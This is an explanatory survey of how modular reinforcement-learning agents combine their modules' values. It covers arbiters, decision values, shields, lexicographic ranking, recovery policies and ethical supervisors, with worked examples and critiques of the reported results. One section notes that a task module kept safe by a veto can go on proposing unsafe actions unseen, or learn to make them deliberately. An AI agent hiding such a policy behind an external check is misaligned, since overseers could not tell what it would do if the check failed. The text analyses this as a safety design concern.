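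In the rabbit world, the arbiter's reward is the test score, which gives 0.5 for an ordinary step and 0 for a capture. Suppose the wolf stands between the rabbit and the food, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Obeying the food module gives an ordinary step and then a capture, worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 over two steps. Obeying the wolf module gives two ordinary steps, worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The arbiter therefore obeys the wolf module, and neither calculation depends on the size of that module's own rewards.

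Simpkins and Isbell treat the arbiter as the dictator that Arrow's theorem requires. One could also say that Arbi-Q has a different dictator in each state. The theorem limits rules that take only the modules' values as input, and Arbi-Q avoids it because its arbiter also receives the state and an external reward.

Simpkins and Isbell claim that Arbi-Q inherits the convergence guarantees of Sarsa. This is safe if the modules learn first and then stay fixed, which their method allows. If the modules and the arbiter learn at the same time, "obey the food module" leads to different moves early and late in training, so the meaning of the arbiter's choices keeps changing. Even with fixed modules, the arbiter can only find the best way of switching between their policies, which can be worse than the best policy available to the agent.

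### The rescaling experiment

To test whether the arbiter would work with a module written by another author, Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten and left the food module unchanged. They trained both GM-Sarsa (the summed-value agent) and Arbi-Q with the original and the rescaled wolf module. GM-Sarsa settled at a clearly lower score with the rescaled module. Arbi-Q scored about as well as GM-Sarsa had with comparable rewards, and rescaling did not lower its score. They published learning curves without a table of scores, so GM-Sarsa's loss is hard to quantify.

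An example shows why the sum is sensitive. Suppose food is two steps away. Counting only the next meal, the food module values a step towards it at −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. A step away leaves the food three steps off, where the best value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62, so the module values that step at −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.46, a gap of 0.34. If the wolf is in roughly the same direction as the food, the wolf module might value the step towards the food 0.05 lower than the step away, so the rabbit goes for the food. After the change, the wolf module's gap is 0.5, which is larger than 0.34, so the rabbit turns back.

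The result for Arbi-Q follows almost directly from its design. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten multiplies all its Q-values by ten but leaves its best action the same, and Arbi-Q uses only that action. The useful finding is that, with comparable rewards, the agent loses little by ignoring the sizes of the values, at least in a world with two modules and four moves. Arbi-Q also learned equally well when Q-learning replaced Sarsa in the modules and the arbiter. This makes sense because a module in control can follow its own best policy, and its estimation errors never enter a sum.

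The comparison is less damaging to summing than it looks. After the rescaling, the summed reward is 2.0 for a meal, 0.9 for an ordinary step and −10.1 for a capture. Compared with an ordinary step, a capture now lowers the reward by ten times as much as a meal raises it. GM-Sarsa therefore pursues a different, more cautious objective, and it scores badly because the test still weighs meals and captures equally. If the wolf module's author had intended the tenfold penalty, GM-Sarsa would be the better agent. Arbi-Q also trained directly on the test score, which GM-Sarsa never received.

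In an agent like Arbi-Q, the scale of a module's rewards does not affect its influence. Which module dominates depends on the arbiter's reward and on how good each module's policy is.

### What the overall reward costs

Designers divide an agent into modules to avoid a huge state space and a complicated reward formula, but a trained arbiter can bring back both. Its reward depends on everything that matters to the agent, so it may need to observe everything. If it observes the whole rabbit world, it needs 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 Q-values, half as many as a single learner. Including the two modules' values, the agent stores 36,250, about seven times as many as GM-Sarsa.

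Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge the problem but point out that the arbiter's table is still smaller than a single learner's if there are fewer modules than actions, and that a designer may be able to give the arbiter a reduced state. The first reduction is often small. The house robot had eight modules and nine actions, so a switch over the full state is only a ninth smaller than a single learner's table. An agent with ten modules and four moves would need a switch two and a half times the size of a single learner's table. They conclude that their method may not suit problems where neither reduction is possible.

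Table size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. A switch chooses between behaviours that already work, so even a poorly trained one can send the robot to a socket or a fire, while an untrained single learner wanders at random. This might make a switch faster to train, but Simpkins and Isbell did not test Arbi-Q against a single learner. In Humphrys's house experiment, the switch scored far above the single learner but below the highest-value rule.

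The second drawback is that someone must design the overall reward. Simpkins and Isbell call this a small burden and offer two rules of thumb: ask what the modules' goals are for, such as living longer, or imagine the score of a video game. These rules work well for a rabbit. For the house robot, the designer must weigh a pile of dust against a fire. Designers make mistakes in such comparisons, like the one that made Humphrys's robot jump in and out of its plug. An arbiter's reward can perhaps be cruder than a single learner's, since the modules already have detailed rewards for their own tasks. But a badly chosen overall reward could still teach the arbiter to neglect a module that works perfectly.

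Humphrys's genetic search used the overall reward only to set the sizes of eight modules' rewards, instead of learning which module to obey in each of 1.2 million states. This suggests that a designer who can score the agent's behaviour as a whole can keep a simple arbiter and tune a few numbers. A switch can change the balance between modules from one state to the next, which these numbers cannot. But a switch has to learn the value of obeying each newly added module in every state, so the arbiter needs more training even though separately written modules can be reused unchanged.

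Neither Lin's switch nor Arbi-Q can choose a compromise. On the original three-module table, they can choose X or Y but never Z, whatever the overall reward. Simpkins and Isbell list this as the first limitation of their method and suggest mixing it with other approaches.

### Learning the weights instead

Tajmajer, in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, kept the sum but let each module learn how much its opinion should count in the current state. Each module is a deep Q-network, and its Q-values are stretched so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1. The stretching alone can produce bad compromises. Suppose a cleaning robot is approaching a wall, and its modules have these values for turning left, going straight and turning right:

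| Module | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The robot drives straight into the wall, although each module on its own would have turned. Tajmajer therefore added a decision value D_i, which estimates how much reward or punishment lies ahead for module i:

D_i(s) ← D_i(s) + α [ |r_i| + γ D_i(s′) − D_i(s) ]

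The absolute value makes a collision count as much as a piece of dirt. The module's Q-values are multiplied by D_i, scaled to between 0 and 1, and by a fixed priority that the user chooses. If the collision module's weight is 0.9 near the wall and the cleaning module's is 0.2, the totals become 0.2, 0.64 and 0.9, and the robot turns right.

Each module learns its decision value from its own rewards, without an overall reward. The scaling removes the units of those rewards, so the method keeps scale invariance but gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. A large decision value means that something relevant to the module is about to happen, whether or not the designer cares much about it, so the user still has to set priorities.

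Tajmajer trained six agents with decision values and six without on a simulated cleaning task with collisions, dirt and a battery, keeping all priorities equal during training and changing them for the test. The reward for each objective then changed by an average of −27.5% with decision values and −69.1% without them. Each percentage is relative to the same method's own score at equal priorities, where the agents with decision values did worse (−75.9 against −38.5 in total reward). Judged by total reward, the agents without decision values were better in six of the ten priority settings. Those with decision values were better in all three settings that put cleaning first and in the one that switched off everything except collision avoidance. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the averages suggest, that decision values protect the robot from collisions when cleaning has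 the highest priority. Tajmajer suspected that decision values add noise far from any reward, where no module's weight stands out and the agent may follow a different module at each step.

An arbiter can also use prediction error to choose between modules. Ring and Schaul's SERL, whose modules all learn from one reward, subtracts each module's predicted error from its Q-values, so a module that is confidently wrong outside its area rarely gains control. Only the winning module updates its Q-values, but all modules update their error predictions. The winner's target uses the best estimate of any module in the next state, so a module can earn credit for passing control to a better one. In a second test, a four-by-four window moved over a random black-and-white picture to find five rewarding spots. One linear module did poorly, but performance rose towards the theoretical maximum as Ring and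 Schaul added modules. They could not construct an optimal solution by hand with fewer than eight. SERL needs no exchange rate between rewards, so its success is not evidence about how to resolve conflicts between drives.

Xue and Alexandre, in *Developmental Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also weighted modules by accuracy, but by how well each predicts the next state. Module i's weight λ_i falls as its prediction error δ_i grows:

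λ_i ∝ (λ_i from the previous step)^ρ × e^(−δ_i² / 2σ²)

The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent keeps favoring the modules it has just been using, and σ sets how sharply errors reduce a module's weight. The agent then sums the modules' action values, each multiplied by its module's weight, so unlike Arbi-Q it can take an action that no single module prefers. A coordination module monitors the total prediction error and, when it stays high, copies the most accurate module and trains the copy on the new situation.

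They tested the system on a 7 by 7 grid whose edges wrap around. A hunter had to catch four prey in a fixed order, each moving in a different diagonal direction, and received a reward of 10 only for the last one. Over 20 runs of 2,000 trials, the system did significantly better than Arbi-Q, and each of its four modules came to specialise in one direction of movement. The evidence is a set of curves from one small task, which suits the method because the prey's movement reveals which module fits. The hunter also pursues its subgoals in sequence, for a single final reward. Predictive accuracy would not help the robot decide whether a meal on the open ground is worth the risk, because its food and safety modules may both predict perfectly what will happen there.

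## Giving safety or ethics modules priority or a veto

The arbiters described so far all weigh danger against reward. Under the summed-value rule, a large enough meal outweighs any penalty from Safety, and a trained arbiter follows Food whenever the overall reward for the meal exceeds the expected penalty for the risk. Some designers think no reward should outweigh a few concerns. They either give one module a veto, which rules out actions regardless of the other modules' values, or rank the modules so that a lower one can choose only among actions that a higher one allows.

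In the three-module table, suppose Safety vetoes any action it values below 3. This rules out crossing the open ground (X), which Safety values at 2. Food's values then decide between the burrow (Y), at 1, and the hedge (Z), at 5, so the agent goes to the hedge. It would still go there if Food's value for X were 10,000 instead of 10.

Multiplying Safety's rewards does not have the same effect. Doubling them makes the totals under the summed-value rule 16 for X, 25 for Y and 20 for Z, so the robot goes home. The larger weight rules out the open ground, but it also magnifies the difference between two actions that are both safe enough, so the robot goes hungry. A large enough food reward would still send it onto the open ground. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) make the same point about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They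 argue that there is no straightforward way to express the ranking of the laws in one reward formula without sometimes giving the agent a reason to put a lower law first.

The threshold of 3 is also in Safety's own units, so the designer has to choose the threshold but doesn't have to decide how many meals an escape from a hawk is worth. Ranking every module is a bad idea. Humphrys's best hand-written program for the house robot, which dealt with its goals in strict order, scored less than half as much as Negotiated W-learning. The case for priority is strongest for one or two concerns, with a threshold that leaves the other modules room to choose.

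### Blocking actions that break a formal rule

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a component called a shield between the learner and its environment. The designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and a rough model of how the environment can respond to actions. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and finds all the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead out of this set of states.

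One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would fill it. The shield also opens the valve when the level gets too low. Between these limits, the learner can find the levels that use the least heating energy.

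A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, as Safety did in the table. It can also act after the choice, replacing the action only if it is unsafe. The learner can instead submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield and the environment together form an ordinary learning problem, so algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one, provided the learner can observe the shield's state where that matters.

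Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task:

| Task | Rule | Result with a shield, against the same learner without one |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions of a grid in order | No crashes, and in one grid no more than two steps on a bomb | No penalties for violations; usually learned faster |
| Car driving round a block | Never hit a wall | Never crashed, while the other car still crashed at the end of training; learned faster |
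| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | No violations; same performance |
| Water tank | As above | Reached the best policy much sooner |

The shield did not reduce reward in any of these experiments. In the grid and the car task, however, a crash also reduced the learner's reward, so acting safely mostly helped with the task. These two are therefore poor tests of how much reward is lost to a veto when a forbidden action would earn a lot. The shields also had very good information. The model of the environment was exact in the grid worlds, and in Seaquest the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen.

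The main obstacle has been getting such a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shielding as well established but little used, because building the models takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. It extends Tempest, a program that constructs shields, to work with ordinary reinforcement-learning tools, and adds a set of small test environments with ready-made models. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not require a finished model. Its shield estimates a model of the environment from data and updates as more arrives. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because the agent may have to try actions that the shield currently blocks to find out whether they are safe.

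### Ranking the objectives

Under lexicographic ordering, Food decides only between actions that Safety values equally, just as the second letters of two words decide their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Applied strictly, this rule would give Food almost no influence, since Safety rarely assigns two actions exactly the same value. Designers therefore loosen the rule in one of two ways.

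Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces to work by Zoltán Gábor and colleagues in 1998, cuts off each value at a level that counts as good enough:

clipped Q_i(s, a) = min( τ_i, Q_i(s, a) )

With a threshold τ of 3, Safety's values for the three actions become 2, 3 and 3. Y and Z tie, and Food breaks the tie in favour of Z. This method chooses the same action as the veto as long as at least one action reaches the threshold.

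Skalse and colleagues instead use a tolerance, τ. The highest-ranked module keeps every action whose value is within τ of the best, the next module does the same among those that remain, and so on. With a tolerance of 3, Safety keeps Y (8) and Z (5), and Food picks Z. With a tolerance of 1, Safety keeps only Y. With a tolerance of 6, it keeps all three, and Food picks the meal on the open ground. Unlike the threshold, which is absolute, the tolerance is measured from the best available action, so it permits a very dangerous action if all the others are about as bad.

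Their version of Q-learning also changes what the lower modules expect:

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [ r_i + γ_i max_{b allowed} Q_i(s′, b) ]

The maximum in a module's value update covers only the actions that higher-ranked modules allow. Suppose the next state offers one action that Food values at 10 but Safety rules out, and another that Food values at 5 and Safety allows. Food's update uses the 5, so its values don't include rewards that it could reach only through forbidden actions.

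Skalse and colleagues proved that, with lookup tables, the method converges on the lexicographically best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' true values. The tolerance condition is strong, because nobody knows the gaps in advance and a tolerance that small leaves the lower modules no influence. In the table's robot example, it would always send the robot home. For larger tolerances, they give a weaker guarantee that the top module's total shortfall is at most about τ / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the shortfall can be up to about 1 for a tolerance of 0.1 and about 30 for a tolerance of 3, because the agent may give up the tolerance again at every step.

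They tested a deep Q-network version and two policy-based versions against three methods that maximise reward subject to a limit on some cost. They ran each method ten times in each world:

- In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and pays a cost for leaving a safe zone. All three ranked agents were quite safe. The Q-network earned the most reward of the safer methods, about as much as agents that ignored the cost.
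- In GridNav, an agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares and is pushed in a random direction a tenth of the time. The Q-network was the safest agent and earned no reward at all. The policy-based versions were about as safe as two of the rival methods and earned more.
- In Intersection, a car crosses dense traffic, with a cost of 1 for each collision and a reward of 10 for arriving. Every method collided about as often as a car driving at random, yet they still learned to arrive more often.

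Skalse and colleagues say that their method "fails gracefully" in the last case, since it improves the second objective when the first is too hard. A designer who ranked safety first would probably disagree, because the car learned to reach its destination without becoming any safer. The results are published as curves, so the violation rates are hard to read precisely. The guarantees apply only to the finished policy, so the agent can be as dangerous as any other while it learns.

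*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a class of problems on which the thresholded method fails and proposes a different way to update the policy for them.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

A robot that works from camera images rarely has a formal model of its surroundings, so its veto has to come from experience. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained two policies. The task policy learns only from the task reward. The recovery policy learns only to reduce risk. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint in the future:

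Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk × (the average of Q_risk(s′, a′))

Here c is 1 if the agent is already violating the constraint and 0 otherwise. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is above a threshold, the agent executes the recovery policy's action instead. Suppose γ_risk is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. A certain collision six steps ahead has a discounted risk of 0.26, so the task policy keeps control. At five steps the risk is 0.33, and the recovery policy takes over.

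The critic cannot learn about collisions without examples, so the team first collected some deliberately, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. They also relabelled the task policy's experience. When the recovery policy took over, they recorded its result as the outcome of the action the task policy had proposed. Otherwise the task policy would never learn that its proposed actions did not advance the task, and would keep proposing them.

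The tests covered six simulated environments, including mazes and a task in which an arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others. The score was the number of successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The other methods completed about as many tasks but violated the constraints far more often. They all trained a single policy both to complete the task and to avoid violations, using either a penalty in the reward or an adjustable weight on risk. On the block task, their results depended heavily on the size of the penalty.

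This is good evidence that separating the goals helps while an agent is still learning, although the real-robot results include only three runs per method. However, the ratio gives the same score of 20 to an agent with 99 successes and 4 violations and to one with 199 successes and 9 violations. Someone who favors a veto because they think no number of successes can make up for a violation would not regard these agents as equal.

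### Supervisors and artificial consciences

A veto can also enforce social or ethical rules. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) adds a rule checker to a trained Pac-Man player. Eating a frightened ghost normally earns 200 points, but the paper's "vegan" rule forbids it. At every step, the supervisor translates the characters' positions into logical facts, a theorem prover determines which moves the rules prohibit, and the player chooses the remaining move it rates highest. The prover uses a logic of obligations in which one rule can override another.

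They used two players, one that had learned to avoid all ghosts and a "hungry" one that had learned to hunt the frightened ones. Each row covers 100 games:

| Player | Rule | Games won | Average score | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids ghosts | None | 88% | 1,189 | 0.05 (any colour) |
| Hungry | None | 87% | 1,504 | 1.70 (any colour) |
| Avoids ghosts | Eat no ghosts | 89% | 1,193 | 0.03 |
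| Hungry | Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 |
| Hungry | Eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 |

The vegan rule lowered the hungry player's score by 292 points, or 19%. The ghosts the player had been eating were worth about 340 points, so the supervisor seems to have removed those points and done no other damage, as a veto should. Stopping the player from eating the last blue ghost took an extra rule against entering four spots in the maze. That rule lowered the score by another 78 points, though some of that may be chance, since each row covers 100 games. For the same reason, 0.00 shows that violations are rare but not that they are impossible.

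Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used a much looser idea of wrongdoing. They annotated the source code of 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, marking every morally significant event, from theft to murder, with a severity from 1 to 3. The games often reward bad behaviour, and in expert walkthroughs 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral.

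Their agent learns Q-values for actions that a language model suggests. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, reads each action as a short sentence and rates how wrong it is. If the rating passes a threshold, the agent subtracts 10 from the action's Q-value, which is in effect a ban. They compared this with the ordinary method of subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent does something wrong, and tried both with a perfect judge that used the annotations. Immorality here is the total severity of harm to others in one episode:

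| Method | Judge | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conscience | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward | Language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban | Language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward | Perfect | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban | Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The last two rows give the most direct comparison of a penalty with a veto. Given the same perfect information, the veto left a tenth as much immorality as the penalty, with almost no loss of progress. The comparison used only one penalty size, and a larger one might have done better.

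With the language model as judge, the ban reduced immorality by 39% (the paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its table). Two of the 25 games account for about half of that reduction. The small loss in performance is less impressive given that the agents completed under 4% of each game. The human walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality score of 14.12. An agent that got that far would meet puzzles it could solve only by doing something wrong, so a ban would reduce its performance much more.

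### Switching instead of forbidding

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues posed the vegan Pac-Man problem in 2019 and solved it without a veto. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), their method first infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour and trains a rule-following policy on it, then trains a second policy on the game's own score. A learned orchestrator chooses which policy to follow at each step.

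The orchestrator resembles Lin's switch, and it learns from feedback that weighs the rule against the score, so the player can still eat a ghost if the score is high enough. Neufeld and colleagues quote its results as an average of 1,268.5 points and 0.03 ghosts per game, against 1,675.9 points for an unconstrained player. That is a 24% loss, whereas the supervised hungry player scored 19% below its own baseline and ate no ghosts. The two teams had different baseline players, so the comparison is rough.

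The orchestrated agent has the advantage that nobody has to write the rule down, but this also means that nobody can read it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* cautions against calling the rule-following policy the "moral" one. A policy that has learned from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts need not represent eating them as forbidden.

### When no action is left

A veto can bar every action. Suppose a hawk is already overhead and Safety values the three actions at 1, 2 and 1.5. All three values are below the veto threshold of 3, but the robot still has to do something. Two vetoes can also bar every action between them, even in an ordinary state. If Food could bar any action it values below 6, it would remove Y and Z, and Safety would remove X.

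Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield always has a safe action to allow, provided that its model is right, the agent starts in a safe state, and the rules can all be satisfied together. The shield keeps the agent out of any state from which breaking a rule might become unavoidable. In their water tank example, it therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, although the tank still has room.

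Neufeld and colleagues encountered the problem when Pac-Man was trapped between two frightened ghosts. In that situation, their supervisor scores each move by the number of rules it obeys minus the number it breaks, and the player picks the move it prefers among those with the highest score. With a single rule, every move that breaks it has the same score, so Pac-Man eats whichever ghost it prefers. Counting rules also treats a minor breach like a serious one. The thresholded method does better here because clipping leaves values below the threshold unchanged. In the hawk example, the values are 1, 2 and 1.5, so the robot takes Y, which has the highest value. Recovery RL similarly falls back on the action that its recovery policy estimates to be least risky.

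Human rules often state what to do after a breach, such as paying for the damage. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, cover duties of this kind, along with exceptions and deadlines, but they do so by penalising violations, which again lets the agent trade violations against reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) looks for the policy with the most reward among those that satisfy all the norms, and leaves conflicts between norms to future work. Probably no design can completely avoid weighing violations, because when every option breaks some rule, the agent has to compare breaches in a way that somebody has decided.

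### When the risk estimate is wrong

A shield is proven to prevent rule violations only as long as the environment behaves as the shield's model allows. One of the Pac-Man violations happened when the environment did something the model excluded, and Pac-Man ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet frightened when the supervisor checked, so the rule did not apply.

Learned estimates are wrong more often, and their errors do not average out, because the task module selects its highest-valued action among those Safety permits. Suppose Food assigns its ten highest values to dangerous actions, and Safety wrongly permits each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. In about 40% of such states, Safety will permit at least one of the ten, and Food will select a dangerous action.

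One response is to keep training the critic, as Recovery RL does with the agent's own experience. This corrects mistakes that lead to collisions, but only after the collisions happen. On the block task, these updates mattered much less than the examples collected before training. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but got significantly worse with fewer. A recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the world also did far better on this task than one without a model. The team suspected that planning compensated for errors in the critic.

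Another way to handle unreliable safety judgements is to apply a threshold to the ratings, which ignores small, unreliable differences between them. Hendrycks and colleagues' moral classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of test questions. When they replaced the threshold with a penalty proportional to the classifier's rating, the immorality score rose from 1.90 to 2.42 and completion fell from 3.64% to 3.08%. A threshold cannot correct a confident mistake, however, and a classifier that receives only the text of an action cannot detect that pulling an innocent-looking lever floods a room.

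### Staying just inside the boundary

Once an action passes the threshold, Safety has no further influence. If two hedges both pass, and Food values them at 5 and 5.1 while Safety values them at 5 and 3.1, the robot takes the second. An agent under a veto therefore has a reason to operate close to the limit whenever doing so increases its task reward.

With an exact shield this is harmless, because the limit already allows for the worst case. A learned, discounted estimate, however, can understate long-term risk. Suppose the agent runs a 1% risk of collision at every step and γ_risk is 0.8. The discounted sum of future risk is only about 0.05, below a threshold of 0.1, yet the chance of a collision over 100 steps is 63%. Setting γ_risk closer to 1 makes the estimate count more of the later risk, but the critic then has to predict much further ahead.

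The experiments above counted violations but not near misses, so there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The obvious remedies are a stricter threshold or letting Safety keep a vote as well as its veto. But if Safety keeps a vote, the robot adds up all three modules' values after Safety has barred X, Y beats Z by 17 to 15, and the robot again goes hungry.

### What a veto hides

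A module may keep making bad proposals if it is never affected by their results. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalizing the learner for proposing an action that gets replaced or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second method, unsafe proposals may well become part of the learned policy, because they are always replaced with safe actions. Penalties do not guarantee that unsafe proposals disappear either, so the shield has to stay on after training.

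Relabelling in Recovery RL has the same effect. The task policy learns that pushing through the other blocks leads to being pulled back, but never learns that doing so topples them. If being pulled back helped with the task, the policy could learn to make the dangerous proposal on purpose. But without relabelling, the arm rarely succeeded. Similarly, in the larger of the two shielded grid worlds, the only agent to find the best path received no penalties for its unsafe proposals.

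Someone who watches only the agent's behaviour would see a safe robot in each case, but would not learn what the task module would do if the veto failed. The simplest response is to leave the veto on permanently and treat it as part of the agent. This is reasonable for a valve, but less so if the veto depends on a sensor that can break or if somebody later copies the task module into another robot.

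A designer can also record the proposals, which the agent computes anyway, to count how often the veto intervenes and check whether that number falls during training. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor already reports each violation, which is how they found the four dangerous spots in the maze. Because they added the supervisor after training, they could also run the same player without it, and they found that it kept the player from eating 1.70 ghosts per game.

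A third option is to use the rules to train the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent, and kept obedience as a separate objective from the game. She reports that this worked regardless of the size of the punishment. This training at least gives the agent an incentive to avoid forbidden actions itself. A designer can check whether it has learned to do so by switching the supervisor off in a simulator, but doing this with a real robot near people would risk the harm the veto is meant to prevent.

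## Do modules overestimate because each expects to be in control?

In Recovery RL, the task policy learned from relabelled experience what happens when another policy takes over. A module trained by Q-learning does not learn this. It values every action as if it alone will control the agent from the next step on. When the modules disagree about that next step, the sum of their Q-values is too high, an error called egocentric overestimation.

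### A robot that never moves

Suppose a robot on an open grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Three goals lie two steps away, to the north, east and west. Each goal has its own module and gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches it. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A step towards a goal leaves it one step away, so the goal's module values that step at 0.9. Staying leaves the goal two steps away and is worth 0.81. A step in any other direction leaves it three steps away and is worth 0.729.

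| Module | Stay | Step north | Step east | Step west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North goal | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| East goal | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| West goal | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.43 | 2.358 | 2.358 | 2.358 |

A step south totals only 2.187, so the summed-value rule picks staying. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the robot stays forever and earns nothing.

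Each module's value would be correct if that module took control after the wasted step, but the robot can walk in only one direction at a time. Its best route reaches one goal on the second step, another on the sixth and the last on the tenth, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.59 + 0.39 = 1.88. Wasting one step first reduces the total to 1.69. The summed Q-values are too high by 0.48 for moving and by 0.74 for staying. Equal errors would have left the ranking unchanged, but the larger error for staying makes it rank above moving.

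With only two goals in opposite directions, staying totals 1.62 and a step towards either goal totals 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629, so the robot moves. With three goals, staying wins when:

3γ² > γ + 2γ³

Dividing by γ and rearranging gives (2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0, which holds whenever γ is between one half and 1. For n equally distant goals in n different directions, the same algebra gives γ > 1/(n − 1), so four goals hold the robot in place at any discount factor above a third, and two never do. The distance cancels out, so even with three goals right next to the robot and γ = 0.9, staying totals 2.7 and stepping onto one of them totals 2.62.

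Removing the option to stay doesn't always get the robot to a goal. If there are four goals two steps away, one in each direction, the robot has to step towards one of them. From there, the total value of going on to the goal is 1 + 3 × 0.656 = 2.97, while the total for going back is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, so the robot walks back and forth and never reaches a goal.

A module avoids this mistake if it evaluates the joint policy, which is the policy the whole agent follows. Suppose the robot always stays. The north module receives 0 now and is in the same state at the next step, so its value for staying must satisfy Q = 0 + 0.9 Q, which gives Q = 0. The other two modules' values for staying are also 0, so the sum is 0. Once a random move takes the robot onto a goal, that step is worth at least 1 and the step before it at least 0.9, so the robot starts to move.

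### States that trap the agent

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem for modules whose values an arbiter adds up. In their version of the three-goal example, the agent "stays" by walking into a wall. They call a state an attractor if:

max_a Σ_i Q_i(s, a) < γ Σ_i max_a Q_i(s, a)

The left side is the best total any one action can reach. The right side is the total for staying put, with each module assuming that it will take its own best action afterwards. In the example, excluding the action of staying, the left side is 2.358 and the right side is 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. The problem arises because each module takes its maximum before the values are summed. The sum of the modules' separate maxima is never lower than the maximum of their sum, and the two are equal only if some action is best for every module.

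The situation resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but Laroche and colleagues point out that ties are not the cause. Suppose two goals give rewards of 1 and 2, the agent can reach either in one step, and the task ends when it reaches one. With γ at 0.9, the modules' values for staying sum to 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 2.7, while going to the better goal is worth 2. The agent stays even though one goal is clearly better, so breaking ties at random changes nothing.

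They also give two conditions that rule out attractors. One is that, for every module, no action is worse than wasting a turn. A scheduler could meet this condition if each module handles one job and working on other jobs only delays it. Navigation doesn't meet it, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Tasks that can end with some goals unfinished don't meet it either.

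The other condition is a low discount factor. If rewards are never negative and the agent can undo every move, no state is an attractor when γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. With four moves the limit is 1/3, which matches the calculation for four goals. Without attractors, the agent keeps making progress towards some goal, but it can still take a route far from the best one.

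### Three assumptions about the next action

Laroche and colleagues compared three ways for a module to value the state that follows an action:

| Method | What the module adds to its reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | γ times its value for its own best next action | Too high where modules disagree |
| Agnostic | γ times the average of its values for all next actions | Too cautious near danger |
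| Empathic | γ times its value for the action the arbiter would choose next | Depends on the arbiter and the other modules |

The Hybrid Reward Architecture used the first two. The empathic method is close to Sarsa but leaves out random exploratory moves. Juozapaitis and colleagues later trained their explainable agents with the same update, which they took from work on teams of agents.

Agnostic modules cannot trap the agent in the three-goal example. Staying is worth γ times the average value of all actions, and at least one action is as good as the average, so some move always beats staying. But these modules assume that future moves are random, which makes the agent cautious near danger. Laroche and colleagues say it would avoid crossing a bridge.

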